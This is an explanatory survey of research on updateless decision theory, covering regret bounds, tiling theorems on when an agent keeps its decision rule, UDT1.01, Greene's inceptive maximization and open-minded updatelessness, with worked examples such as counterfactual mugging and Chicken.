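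*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* therefore looks for a class of fair problems. It calls a model "regret-free" if an agent optimizing for that model would not expect to have done better by optimizing for another. It conjectures that if all the models are regret-free, the agent will do at least as well as it would by optimizing for any model that keeps passing the filter. Several attempts to prove or disprove the conjecture failed, and the writeup describes it as probably false.

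### Following hypotheses that keep their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a more developed theory of repeated choice for agents that can't work out all the consequences of what they know. The theory is meant to cover bets on remote digits of pi and games in which other players predict the agent. Assuming that an agent knows every mathematical fact can lead to contradictions when its environment contains a description of the agent.

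Roughly, their standard requires an agent to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and to follow those that deliver the high rewards they promise. An unlucky early belief therefore can't make the agent reject a good hypothesis forever, as it may make an agent in the 5-and-10 problem reject the $10. The agent also can't keep trusting a hypothesis whose promised reward always lies one press ahead, like the ones about the button.

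The standard removes the need to specify a stage of deliberation, but it seems to leave open when the agent tests each hypothesis and which series of problems it faces. An agent that tests a hypothesis infinitely often may test it only at rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, or may ignore it for the first million rounds. The same promise may be false in a series where Omega asks for money every round and true in one where Omega asks in half the rounds. The schedule of tests and the series of problems therefore probably determine some of what f(n) determines in policy selection, though this is an inference from the standard that Oesterheld and colleagues do not prove.

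They do prove a folk theorem about the strategies that such agents can converge to when playing each other. In repeated games, folk theorems show that many different outcomes can be stable, often including both mutual cooperation and mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Such a result suggests that rationality in their sense won't determine how a game between two agents ends.

### Regret as a standard

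Vanessa Kosoy, who applies the theory of machine learning to such questions, argued in a 2019 exchange with Demski that we should begin with the guarantees an agent satisfies rather than the inner workings of its algorithm. She often considers a regret bound, which limits how far the agent's total utility can fall below that of the best strategy in some comparison class. For example, if the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 100 units, the agent falls short of that strategy by at most 0.01 units per round on average.

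Kosoy argues for this standard because it refers directly to expected utility. It doesn't require an agent to make good predictions or to reason by formal logic. Algorithms that achieve good regret bounds may still make predictions, in which case we know why the predictions are useful. She was not convinced that logic had a similar connection to doing well. If a theorem shows that no agent can achieve a given bound, we also know to stop requiring it.

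The standard doesn't settle what regret means when a predictor responds to the agent. An agent that refuses to pay in the mugging on the first ten digits of pi receives nothing. If we hold Omega's actual behaviour fixed, paying would have lost the agent $300 on the three even digits and gained it nothing, so it has nothing to regret. If we let Omega respond to the alternative strategy, paying would have earned $69,700, so the agent's regret is large. Demski said he was less sure than Kosoy which notion of regret was relevant and was looking for one that captured what he wanted to understand.

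Kosoy and Demski also disagreed about where the repeated problems should come from. Kosoy argued that an agent has to learn from some training sequence, and that decision problems without one may be poor starting points or make no sense. Demski accepted that an agent has to learn the rules of chess from somewhere, but he wanted it to learn to play well by thinking, without needing thousands of physical games. In his view, learning from computation gives an agent many practice attempts before its first real one.

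Kosoy's "Turing reinforcement learning", which she called half-baked, gives an agent something like this ability. The agent has a computer and decides which programs to run and when. Suppose it learns that its environment follows a short program that takes too long to run when a decision is due. In its free time, it may discover a longer program that gives the same answers much faster, and use it when it has to act. Kosoy expected this to lead to better regret bounds for the same computing resources but had not worked out the details. The designer would still have to choose a prior over hypotheses, and the quality of a Bayesian regret bound depends on that prior.

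She also suggested a game with no fixed deliberation length. Two programs receive each other's code, and each must have an answer ready at every moment. After each step, the game ends with probability ε, and if it ends, the programs' current answers determine the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program can begin by cooperating, simulate the other program, and then copy its latest answer.

Suppose ε is 0.001 and the copying program takes ten steps to respond. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 5. A program that defects from the start has about a 1% chance of receiving 5 before the other responds and otherwise receives 1, so its expected payoff is about 1.04, compared with 3 for cooperating throughout. Waiting to defect at the last moment doesn't help, because neither program can predict when that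 will be. Kosoy claims that two copying programs are in equilibrium when ε is small enough. However, ε still controls deliberation, since the programs run for about 1/ε steps on average.

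## When would a reasoner keep its decision rule as it thinks longer?

No proposal for updateless choice yet comes with a proof that an agent's earlier stages will accept what its later stages do. Demski conjectured such a result for policy selection but left it vague. Researchers have proved similar results, called *tiling* results, for simpler agents. A property tiles if an agent that has it would keep it in its later selves and in any successor it builds, much as a single tile repeats across a floor.

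Tiling makes precise the idea of endorsement, the reading of Demski's goal in which no stage wants to overrule a later one. *Understanding Trust* (2025), which Demski wrote with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, divides an agent into moments that each make one choice. An earlier moment trusts a later one if it can modify the later one but doesn't prefer to. Endorsement then means that the best action that changes a later choice has no more expected utility than the best action that leaves later choices alone. Whether this holds depends on which modifications are available, so each theorem has to specify them.

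The earliest work on tiling, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff in 2013, concerned agents that act only when they can prove that an action meets some standard. To approve a successor that reasons in the same formal system, such an agent would have to prove that whatever the system proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can't prove this about itself. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski said in a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, his 2024 call for people to work on tiling, that he had lost interest in the proof-based approach because results about probabilities seemed strong enough and needed solutions that looked less suspicious.

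### An agent that chooses its whole policy

The simplest theorem concerns UDT 1.1, which picks the policy with the highest expected utility under a prior p. Some of the agent's actions are self-modifying, which means they fix what it will do after some other observation. Each has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, the counterpart of rewiring a circuit with a soldering iron is pretending to use the iron. A policy's *effective policy* produces the same behavior without self-modification. It replaces every self-modifying action with its counterpart and directly specifies the choices that the modifications would have forced.

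The theorem assumes Policy Fairness, which means that policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, because that policy's effective policy contains no modifications and has the same expected utility.

Suppose an agent makes one choice before Omega tosses the coin in counterfactual mugging and another if the coin lands tails. Before the toss, it can do nothing or rewire itself. With the amounts used earlier, its options are:

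| Before the toss | Policy's choice for tails | What the agent does on tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Pay | Pays | +$4,950 |
| Does nothing | Refuse | Refuses | $0 |
| Rewires itself to pay | Either | Pays | +$4,950 |
| Rewires itself to refuse | Either | Refuses | $0 |

UDT 1.1 has no reason to rewire itself, because rewiring can't improve on the best policy in the first row. An agent that decides by its latest beliefs would refuse to pay after tails. If it foresees this before the toss, it can raise its expected winnings from $0 to $4,950 by rewiring itself to pay, so its way of deciding does not tile.

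If Omega paid an extra $1 to agents that had actually rewired themselves, even UDT 1.1 would rewire itself. The Policy Fairness assumption rules out such payments. Every tiling theorem seems to need a similar assumption, because otherwise an environment could penalize agents just for not rewiring themselves.

The theorem has little bearing on thinking longer, because UDT 1.1 makes all its choices in a single maximization and afterwards only carries out the result or repeats the calculation. The theorem no longer applies if the coin is a digit of pi and the agent recalculates at each stage with that stage's probabilities. An agent that gives "odd" a probability of one half at one stage would rewire itself to pay if it expected that at a later stage it would lower that probability to 0.005 and refuse.

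Demski and his coauthors want tiling results to respect the Vingean Principle, which says that an agent should be able to trust its later self without predicting exactly what that self will do. *Seeking Collaborators* explains that this rules out using a reflective oracle, a convenient but imaginary device that can report the output of any computation, including the agent's own. An agent with this device could easily trust its later self because it could foresee that self's every action, but a real agent can't foresee the results of all its later thinking.

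### An agent that makes one choice at a time

UDT 1.0 is more realistic in this respect, because it can be uncertain about its other choices. But as in the earlier choice between $10 and $20, it may fail to coordinate with itself, which can give it a reason to modify itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again, telling it that this is the second time. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is 90% sure that it will press red the second time, pressing red the first time is worth $4.50 and pressing green is worth $1. Pressing green and rewiring itself to press green again is worth $10, so it will rewire itself.

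A theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore needs an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, the agent judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as the action it would actually take. The button game violates this because pressing green twice is the better policy, but the agent judges green to be the worse action.

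UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action if Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination hold. Suppose it did strictly prefer one after some observation. The effective version of its policy would be just as good overall, so by Policy Coordination the agent would judge the effective version's action to be at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the strict preference.

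Demski and his coauthors found this unsatisfying because the agent's trust comes from a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good" rather than from how it makes decisions.

### Trusting a calculation before doing it

Their main theorem for UDT 1.0 makes the agent reason about its own decision rule. It has five assumptions:

- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying action fixes exactly one other choice and can't force a further self-modification.
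- Fine-Grained Fairness: a self-modifying action is worth the same as its harmless twin together with the choice it would have forced.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it chooses by the UDT 1.0 rule, though it need not know which actions the rule will select.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair of actions.
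- Faith in Joint Argmax: if the agent supposes that it will later do whatever belongs to the best pair, it expects its best current action to earn at least as much as that pair.

The conclusion is again that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. To see why, suppose it chooses A or B now and X or Y later, with these expected utilities:

| | X later | Y later |
|---|---|---|
| A now | 6 | 9 |
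| B now | 4 | 7 |

The most valuable modification is to do A and force Y. By Fine-Grained Fairness, this is worth 9, the value of the best pair. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects at least 9 from doing A now and later taking whichever action belongs to the best pair. By Action Coordination, that later action will also look best on its own, and by Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent will take it anyway. Doing A without forcing the later choice is therefore worth at least 9, and no modification is worth more.

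In this theorem, the agent can later work out which action its rule selects, even though it doesn't know this at the earlier moment. The theorem relies on Faith in Joint Argmax for this step, and that assumption is demanding. Suppose the agent thinks there is a one in three chance that its rule will select X. It values leaving the choice open at 2/3 × 9 + 1/3 × 6 = 8, so it would rather force Y, which is worth 9. To satisfy the assumption, it has to know (or overestimate) the value of the best pair before it knows which pair is best. *Understanding Trust* compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and calls it almost a violation of the Vingean Principle.

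The agent also uses the same prior p at both moments, so it can't judge its options by better beliefs at the later one. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that chooses by P_10 at one stage and P_1000 at another.

An appendix proves a variant in which the agent needs this kind of faith only for one choice at a time, but the variant adds the condition that learning one of its choices must never change which action looks best elsewhere. The button game violates this condition even for an agent that expects to press green, because the agent would switch to red if it learned that its other choice was red.

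Demski and his coauthors describe their results as mathematical sketches. They consider the limits on self-modification severe and expect that some, but not all, could be removed. An agent that learns from experience can't learn whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never sees all the consequences. The proofs also involve expectations about the agent's own expectations, and Demski and his coauthors did not build a system that handles these without contradiction. Paul Christiano and colleagues had proposed one in 2013, but no program could carry out its calculations.

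### Treating the results of thinking as observations

*Understanding Trust* offers only conjectures about agents whose beliefs change as they compute. It aims for such an agent to use the results of its thinking whenever that helps, so that a terrible early prior does little harm. An ordinary updateless agent already uses observations this way, as a version of counterfactual mugging with a biased coin shows.

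Every bias is equally likely, and Omega first shows the agent some demonstration flips. If the final flip lands heads, Omega asks for $10, and if it lands tails, Omega pays $100 to an agent that would have paid. Suppose ten demonstration flips all land heads, so the chance of another head is 11/12. If Omega considers what the agent would do after those same ten flips, being willing to pay is worth

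1/12 × $100 − 11/12 × $10 ≈ −$0.83,

and the agent should refuse. If Omega instead averages over every demonstration the agent might have seen, the agent should pay whatever it sees, and always paying is worth $45. As in the earlier example with an auxiliary bit, the agent should use the evidence only if Omega holds it fixed when imagining the alternative.

To extend this to computation, we have to say what an agent observes when it thinks. Demski and his coauthors take the observation to be the agent's full list of probabilities, so a policy assigns an action to each list, as in policy selection. But a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences each day, and a sentence that states all of a day's probabilities is far longer than any sentence on that day's list. The inductor therefore has no probabilities for the observations that an updateless agent needs to plan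 for.

Sam Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian Logical Induction supplies the missing probabilities. Let Q be a possible price list for day n, and let Q[φ] be the price it gives to the sentence φ. Apart from some rounding, the construction requires that

P_(n−1)(φ | day n's list is Q) = Q[φ],

P_(n−1)(φ) = the sum, over every Q, of P_(n−1)(day n's list is Q) × Q[φ].

The second rule is the averaging from the murder example. Garrabrant and colleagues proved it for logical inductors only in the long run. Eisenstat's construction requires it every day, and a day's thinking becomes an ordinary Bayesian update on the new price list.

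This seems to be what an earlier stage needs to trust a later one, but an inductor can satisfy the rules by being certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's. It then gives probability 0 to any change of mind, so an agent with these beliefs would have no reason to plan for one.

Demski and his coauthors conjecture that further requirements would make a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 possible. One is that the expectation of a sum should equal the sum of the expectations. Another, suggested by Martín Soto, is that an agent that believes a general claim should also believe its instances, even those too long for the inductor to assign a probability to. Soto and Demski earlier developed a version of UDT for logical inductors, but *Understanding Trust* calls it "not a very good one", and it led to no tiling theorem. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a "limited tiling result" for a decision theory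 based on logical induction but doesn't state its assumptions.

### Allowing the agent to make mistakes

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a later manuscript with no sign of peer review, weakens the most demanding assumption by letting the agent's value for leaving a choice open fall short of the best pair's value by up to ε. The rest of the proof doesn't enlarge this error, so a modification can look better than leaving the choice open by at most ε. In the example with A and B, the agent valued the open choice at 8 instead of 9, so ε is 1 and forcing Y looks better by exactly 1.

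The manuscript then uses the theory of bounded inductive rationality, described above, to argue that if the agent faces the same choices round after round, its average shortfall tends to 0. The agent may also be wrong about which later action is best or what its own rule will do. These errors also vanish on average if its estimates track the rewards it receives and its inductor's beliefs are well calibrated on the action comparisons that matter to the choice.

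The average error can tend to 0 even if the errors never stop. An agent that misjudges by 1 at rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on has an average error of 0.000007 over the first million rounds. Each time it misjudges, it might still prefer to modify itself. The damage is limited as long as a modification determines only one choice, as the manuscript assumes, but a single error could be serious for an agent that can rewrite itself completely.

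The main theorem also assumes that the probability of each later choice doesn't depend on the earlier choice. In the manuscript's example of what can go wrong otherwise, A is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the later choice, and B is worth 0.8 or 0.1 in the same two cases, so A is better in both. But an agent that expects the bad case after A and the good case after B will value A at 0.2 and B at 0.8. Evidential reasoning in Newcomb's problem relies on such correlations, so the theorem leaves out many of the cases for which people developed updateless theories.

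One way to drop this assumption is to have the agent try every combination of choices infinitely often, in a shrinking fraction of the rounds. It can test a modification by performing the harmless twin and making the choice that the modification would force, so it never has to make an irreversible change. This method doesn't help an agent that chooses only once.

Even this version doesn't show that a reasoner at an early stage would endorse choices made with better beliefs. *Tiling Without Omniscience* uses a single round's prices to compare modifying the agent with leaving it alone, and never uses the later round's prices to value the later choice. It lists the case where a successor runs its own inductor as an open question, because there are then two sets of prices.

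Demski's work has moved towards a similar question. According to *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from the AI safety training programme MATS, he is studying agents that do update on what they learn. He models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when one should trust the other. Few people have worked on these problems, and in 2024 Demski knew of nobody else still working on tiling. According to his *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), two of his four mentees from spring 2025 became his coauthors, and the group has continued to meet weekly.

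### When past and present selves disagree

An agent at different stages of its thinking may disagree with itself about how its actions affect other situations, as well as about a digit of pi. In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) tries to design an updateless agent that can handle such disagreements. An algorithm is planned for the eighth of ten posts, but the sequence's page lists only the first five. This account follows the outline in those early posts.

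Diffractor starts with the computation needed to choose a whole policy. Suppose an agent acts at ten steps, with two possible observations and two possible actions at each. It needs an action for each of 1,023 histories, so it has 2¹⁰²³ policies to compare, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷, and it has to know what each would lead to. Descriptions of UDT 1.1 usually put this information in the prior without explaining how the agent got it. No shortcut works in every environment, because an environment could reward one policy and punish all the others.

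The alternative is to consider only environments with more structure and to improve the policy in small steps. Diffractor first assumes that a small change in an action's probability changes the probabilities of later observations proportionally. The agent can then consider each choice's influence separately, without examining every combination of choices.

Vanessa Kosoy's update rule for agents that plan for the worst case also helps. When such an agent reaches a situation, it remembers how likely it was to get there and how much utility it expected from not getting there. An example shows why this matters. An agent sees red or blue with equal probability. After red, it can take a sure utility of 5 or gamble, and after blue, it has no choice. It doesn't know which of two environments it is in. In the first, the gamble gives 10 and blue gives 0. In the second, the gamble gives 2 and blue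 gives 10.

| Policy after red | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure 5 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Gamble | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 | 5 |

Before seeing the colour, the agent plans to gamble. If it sees red and then ignores blue, the worst case is 5 for the sure payment and 2 for the gamble, so it abandons its plan and takes the payment. Under Kosoy's rule, it keeps the probability of 0.5 and the utility it expected from blue, which was 0 in the first environment and 5 in the second. Its totals therefore stay the same, and it gambles as planned. Past and future selves agree exactly in her setting, but the rule assumes that the agent already knows the possible environments.

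Diffractor concludes that an agent doesn't need to trace how each choice affects every other situation. It can keep track of how a choice affects its overall expected utility, perhaps from a rough sense that keeping secrets tends to pay. The approximate savings in the ten-step example are:

| What the agent keeps track of | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| How each whole policy affects each observation | More than 10³¹¹ |
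| How each choice affects every other situation | About 2 million |
| How each later choice affects present expected utility | About 2,000 |

The last figure still roughly doubles with each extra step. Grouping similar situations could reduce it much further, but Diffractor didn't know a principled way to group them.

### Results that the agent couldn't plan for

Diffractor calls an observation "plannable" if the agent can decide in advance how to respond to it. When an agent evaluates its plans, it learns things such as "this action has little effect on what happens elsewhere". These observations are unplanned, because they affect what the agent does but its plan has no entry for them. Adding entries for them makes the plan larger, and evaluating the larger plan produces more unplanned observations.

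By the same reasoning as in Good's theorem, a logical inductor should in the long run expect to do at least as well by letting its later self respond to these results as by deciding now. Diffractor points out that this assumes deciding on an action now is never worth more than the value the agent expects its later self to give that action if it waits. The assumption fails if the agent's later estimates will be predictably wrong. It also fails in Agent Simulates Predictor, where committing early to taking only one box is worth $1,000,000. If the agent waits and works out that the box is empty, its later self will value taking only that box at $0.

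UDT1.01 divides the decision between past and present selves according to where an action has its effects:

- For effects on the future, the agent uses its present beliefs.
- For effects on its past, which can happen if someone predicted its action, it uses the beliefs of the past self that expected the action to affect it.
- For effects on situations that didn't come about, it uses the beliefs of the latest self that didn't yet know which situation would.

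It also makes a correction for the special power of early commitments, in case a past self expected the present one to overlook it.

In the mugging with a digit of pi, the agent uses what it knows now to judge the loss of $100. For the $10,000 it would have received if the digit had been odd, it uses the beliefs of its last self that didn't know the parity. An earlier self would have preferred to leave the commitment to this better-informed self, and a later one would no longer have cared about the odd case.

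This gives a reason to prefer one stage's beliefs over another's, and policy selection offers no such reason. But a reasoner may learn a digit's parity gradually. If its probability for "odd" falls from 0.5 to 0.02 and then to 0.005, it is hard to say which was the last stage at which it didn't know the parity.

The past self's wishes also don't bind the agent absolutely. The present self can break a commitment if keeping it turns out to be far worse than the past self expected. In Diffractor's example, an agent that made a promise when one life was at stake need not keep it when the world is at stake.

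Diffractor claims that, for any way of responding to plannable observations and any history, using UDT1.01 slightly more often after that history does at least as well as using any other algorithm slightly more often. Diffractor calls the assumptions behind this result "concerningly strong". The optimality is local, because the result compares small changes made one history at a time. It doesn't rule out that a large coordinated change would do better, as switching both choices to green would in the button game.

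UDT1.01 also doesn't yet work with a logical inductor, which would need sensible beliefs about exponentially many situations. Diffractor found a way to represent such beliefs implicitly and produce them on request, but that wasn't enough to run the algorithm with an inductor.

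## Should later thought be bound by earlier thought?

UDT1.01 lets a reasoner break some of its past self's commitments, while policy selection holds it to whatever policy it chose at an early stage. The two designs differ in how much they require a reasoner to defer to an earlier self that knew less, and some philosophers think it has no duty to defer at all.

### Choosing from the beginning

Before the toss in counterfactual mugging, an agent that would refuse to pay has a reason to rewrite itself, because agents that pay do better on average. This is true even of what philosophers call a sophisticated chooser, which predicts what it will do later and makes only plans that it will carry out. It foresees that it would refuse, so it never plans to pay and never breaks a plan.

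*Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) develops this kind of reasoning into a general theory. Greene rejects the usual assumption that a rational agent does whatever is best at the time of decision. One of his examples, from Derek Parfit, is a man stranded in a desert. A passing driver who is good at predicting people will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 when they arrive. Once he is in town, paying gains him nothing, so a man who does what is best at that moment will keep the money. The driver foresees this and leaves him in the desert.

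Defenders of causal decision theory have said that such predictors reward irrationality. Greene answers that the driver cares only about whether the man will pay. A man who would feel so guilty about cheating her that paying was the best thing for him would get his ride and be rational by the causal standard. Other defenders say that the man left behind suffers because he can't bind himself in advance. Greene points out that a man with enough charm to talk the driver into helping would also do well, yet nobody concludes that everyone else suffers for lack of charm. The driver leaves people behind because of what they would do in town. We can still insist that keeping the money is rational, but then we have to accept that being rational is a disadvantage.

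If we shouldn't judge a plan from the present, we need another point from which to judge it. The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed that agents stick to resolutions they have made, but this doesn't help an agent who had no warning of the prediction and so resolved nothing. Under Greene's rule, *inceptive maximization*, the agent now follows the plan that would have had the highest expected utility at the beginning. He leans towards taking "the beginning" to mean the beginning of everything. If it meant the agent's birth, a prediction made a moment before birth would call for different behaviour from one made a moment after.

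He goes back so far because of cases with more than one predictor. Suppose someone offers an agent $1,000. One psychologist has already put $1,000,000 in the agent's account if he predicted that it would refuse. Even earlier, another psychologist put in $1,000,000,000 if she predicted that it would accept. Each is right 90% of the time.

| Standpoint | Value of planning to accept | Value of planning to refuse |
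|---|---|---|
| Before both predictions | $900,101,000 | $100,900,000 |
| Between the predictions | $101,000 | $900,000 |
| After both predictions | $1,000 | $0 |

An agent required to follow every plan that was best at some earlier time would have to both accept and refuse. If it follows only the plan that was best at the beginning, it accepts, and agents that accept tend to end up hundreds of millions of dollars richer.

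Greene's beginning is a point in time, not a state of ignorance. If the man learns in town that the driver was only guessing, he doesn't have to pay her. Greene criticizes Christopher Meacham's rival theory for judging plans by the agent's initial beliefs. An agent with no evidence wouldn't know whether the prediction was still to come. If it thought the chance of this was below one in a thousand and valued rescue at $1,000,000, it would plan to keep the $1,000.

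This makes the argument less useful for a reasoner that is still computing. Greene's cases concern predictions, not mathematics, but we can try his rule on the earlier problems. It works in Agent Simulates Predictor, where a plan of taking one box earns $1,000,000 whether or not the agent later works out the forecast. In the mugging with a digit of pi, however, an agent that evaluates plans from the beginning using its present knowledge knows that the digit is even, so a plan of paying just loses $100. To favour paying, the agent would have to set aside the digit as well as the date, and Greene's good reason for setting aside the date doesn't apply to the digit.

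### When the earlier stage knew too little

An early stage's wish to rewrite a later one counts against the later one only if the early stage has good judgement. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024), Demski has an imaginary critic argue for binding on the grounds that any agent that is not fully updateless has an incentive to make itself more updateless. Demski replies that he knows of no tiling theorem showing that an updateless agent would not modify itself, and he expects an agent with a broad prior to do so out of ignorance. The tiling theorems he and his coauthors published the next year need strong assumptions.

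Demski also gives an example meant to weaken the intuition behind paying. Omega asks for $100 on the usual terms, and the agent pays. Omega then returns every week, forever, with the same request based on the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the agent would have received $10,000 every week. Under the original prior, each week's deal is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent never stops paying. Demski suspects that many people who would pay once will feel foolish by the hundredth week, when they have handed over $10,000, and even more foolish if a digit of pi had been used instead of a coin.

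A broad prior can make things worse. Suppose an agent on Earth initially assigned a probability of one half to living in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to refuse muggings. If the lizards pay $20,000, refusing is worth 0.5 × $20,000 = $10,000 under that prior, and paying is worth only 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475. The agent will therefore refuse to pay Omega on Earth, even long after it has learned that there are no lizards. A probability of one in a million has the same effect if the lizards pay more than about $4.95 billion. An agent needs a broad prior to learn which world it is in, but such a prior includes many worlds like Lizard World.

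The critic answers that the agent departs from what looks best on Earth only when it has a good reason according to its prior, and that it has no better description of reality than that prior. Demski replies that a reason according to the prior need not be a good reason. Someone can believe that their later beliefs will be more accurate than their present ones without knowing what those later beliefs will be. Demski then imagines people who want to build an updateless AI that uses their own prior, but have only narrowed it down to two candidates. If one candidate would lead to catastrophe, they will want the AI to find out which is right and act on the answer, instead of compromising between the two forever. The critic agrees, and Demski points out that real people are in the same position, because we are still working out which prior we endorse.

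Demski considers a condition he calls eventual learning. The agent may choose using old beliefs, but those beliefs must keep being updated so that every fact eventually affects its choices. If the beliefs it uses are always 52 weeks out of date, it pays Omega 52 times on a single coin, loses $5,200 and stops. But if Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent always pays, because the beliefs it uses never include the latest result.

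This seems close to what most people would want, but it gives up endorsement, since before the toss the agent would have preferred to keep paying. Someone must also choose the length of the delay, since three weeks and ten years both satisfy the condition, just as policy selection allows many choices of f(n). Demski says he doesn't necessarily regard eventual learning as a true requirement of rationality. He also sketches an alternative, which he admits is hand-wavy. The hypotheses in the prior would bargain over the policy, and a demanding hypothesis like Lizard World would get only a fair share.

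### Which facts should an agent ignore?

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that an agent faces the same dilemma over every fact: whether to let its choices depend on it. If an agent's choices can depend on a digit of pi, it can win bets about the digit, but it loses the benefit of coordinating with the version of itself that would have existed if the digit had been different. In a game like Chicken, if its choices can depend on what the other driver does, it avoids crashes but invites bullying.

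Soto argues that an agent can't learn everything, then decide what to use, and still keep the benefit of being updateless, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned. If the decision didn't depend on what it had learned, the agent would be updateless. He allows an exception for an agent that knows exactly where a fact will matter. If the digit's parity is useful only as an answer on a quiz show, the agent can commit to computing it there and forgetting it afterwards. Usually, though, an agent doesn't know which situations it will meet or which facts will help in them.

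Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it responds to whatever it learns in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the agent still has to decide in advance which of its choices may depend on which facts. He sees no rule for this that holds whatever the agent believes.

A small example shows how much follows from this. Suppose an agent must decide now, once and for all, whether its choices may depend on a certain digit. With probability m it will face a mugging on the digit, and otherwise it will go on a quiz show that pays $100 for naming the digit's parity. An agent that can use the digit wins $100 on the show and refuses the mugging. One that can't use it guesses on the show, for an average of $50, and pays in the mugging, which is worth $4,950 in advance. Using the digit is better if

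50(1 − m) > 4,950m,

or m < 1%. An agent that puts m at 0.5% should use the digit, and one that puts it at 2% should ignore it. No rule that leaves out m can give both of them the right answer.

But each agent has a right answer by its own beliefs, so the argument shows that the answer depends on a prior without showing that an agent can't find it. A Bayesian with a complete prior and enough computing power could work out the best policy for every fact. Soto doesn't claim to have proved the problem unsolvable, and he thinks agents could conceivably notice that certain kinds of fact are usually safe to learn. Diffractor's results, as Soto describes them, similarly rely on the assumption that the environment doesn't contain too many facts that are harmful to learn.

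Dependence on a prior is a more serious problem for a reasoner with limited computing power, because the reasoner needs a value for m before it has thought much. Soto found the same problem with adding earlier stages to policy selection. Agents with different priors may also commit to policies that clash, as in a commitment race.

### Treating mathematics differently from observation

An agent could limit the damage by being updateless about observations only. It would pay Omega when the outcome depends on a real coin, but refuse when it depends on a digit of pi that the agent has worked out. Thinking would then never lead the agent to choose worse by its own current standards, and it would have less reason to rush into commitments. It would lose money in logical muggings, but these may be rare.

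Demski came close to this position in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, where he wrote that updatelessness still seemed worthwhile for empirical uncertainty but did not seem to make sense for logical uncertainty. He found it "quite uncomfortable" to treat the two so differently, and his intuition was that there is no clean division between them.

Suppose one agent computes a digit of pi and another reads it in a reliable table. Both are certain that the digit is even. If only computation counts as logical, the first agent refuses to pay Omega, while the second treats what it read as an observation and pays. If the second agent then checks the table by doing the calculation, it stops paying, though its beliefs haven't changed. We could instead count anything that reveals a mathematical fact as logical, but then we need to sort observations by what they reveal, and many reveal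 both mathematical and empirical facts. For example, an agent that sees a computer's output learns something about the machine and something about the program.

Demski suggests instead that an agent could learn to be updateless. Its designers would look for learning guarantees that lead it to the right answers in the problems that updateless decision theory gets right, rather than give it a fixed prior to obey. Average decision theory shows roughly how this might work, since it favours paying without treating the agent's earlier beliefs as special.

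Demski came to this idea partly because updateless agents have trouble predicting each other. He argues that even agents that reason by proof do something like learning. For instance, FairBot is a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it can prove that the other player will. When researchers calculate step by step what such programs do, FairBot behaves like a player in a repeated game who cooperates until the other player defects, then never cooperates again. Demski thought that if updateless agents each learned which kinds of ignorance are useful, their standpoints might be more likely to match, but he was unsure whether this would help them cooperate.

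This approach suits problems that come up repeatedly. An agent that faces a single enormous mugging has nothing to learn from unless it can practise on similar imagined cases, and then someone has to specify which cases are similar. In a comment on Demski's post, Wei Dai more cautiously suggested using superhuman amounts of computation to find flaws in decision theories before using that much to follow any particular one.

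### Revising the prior when new possibilities appear

A reasoner at an early stage may not have thought of a possibility that matters, and its probabilities cannot capture that ignorance. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin propose that an agent that later becomes aware of such a possibility should revise its prior to the one it should have had at the start, given what it can now conceive of. The agent then follows the policy that is best under the revised prior, without updating on what it has observed.

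Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a driver who can predict her. The driver moves first, and Alice sees the move before she chooses. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the driver swerves, −1 if she swerves and the driver goes straight, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if Alice would go straight whatever it does, and otherwise goes straight. Alice therefore commits to going straight and expects 0.

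The predictor goes straight anyway. It now occurs to Alice for the first time that the driver might be crazy and go straight whatever she does. Let c be the probability she should have given this at the start. Always going straight is worth −10c, since she crashes only into crazy drivers. Swerving whenever the other driver goes straight is worth −1, since both kinds of driver will then go straight.

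| Revised prior for a crazy driver | Always go straight | Swerve if the driver goes straight | What Alice does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.5 | −1 | Goes straight |
| 50% | −5 | −1 | Swerves |

The 5% row shows how this differs from ordinary learning. A normal predictor who foresaw that Alice would go straight would have swerved, so if Alice updated on the driver's move, she would be nearly certain that going straight would cause a crash, and she would swerve. The open-minded Alice goes straight because the policy was still good at the start. A closed-minded Alice would go straight in both rows because she would ignore the new possibility.

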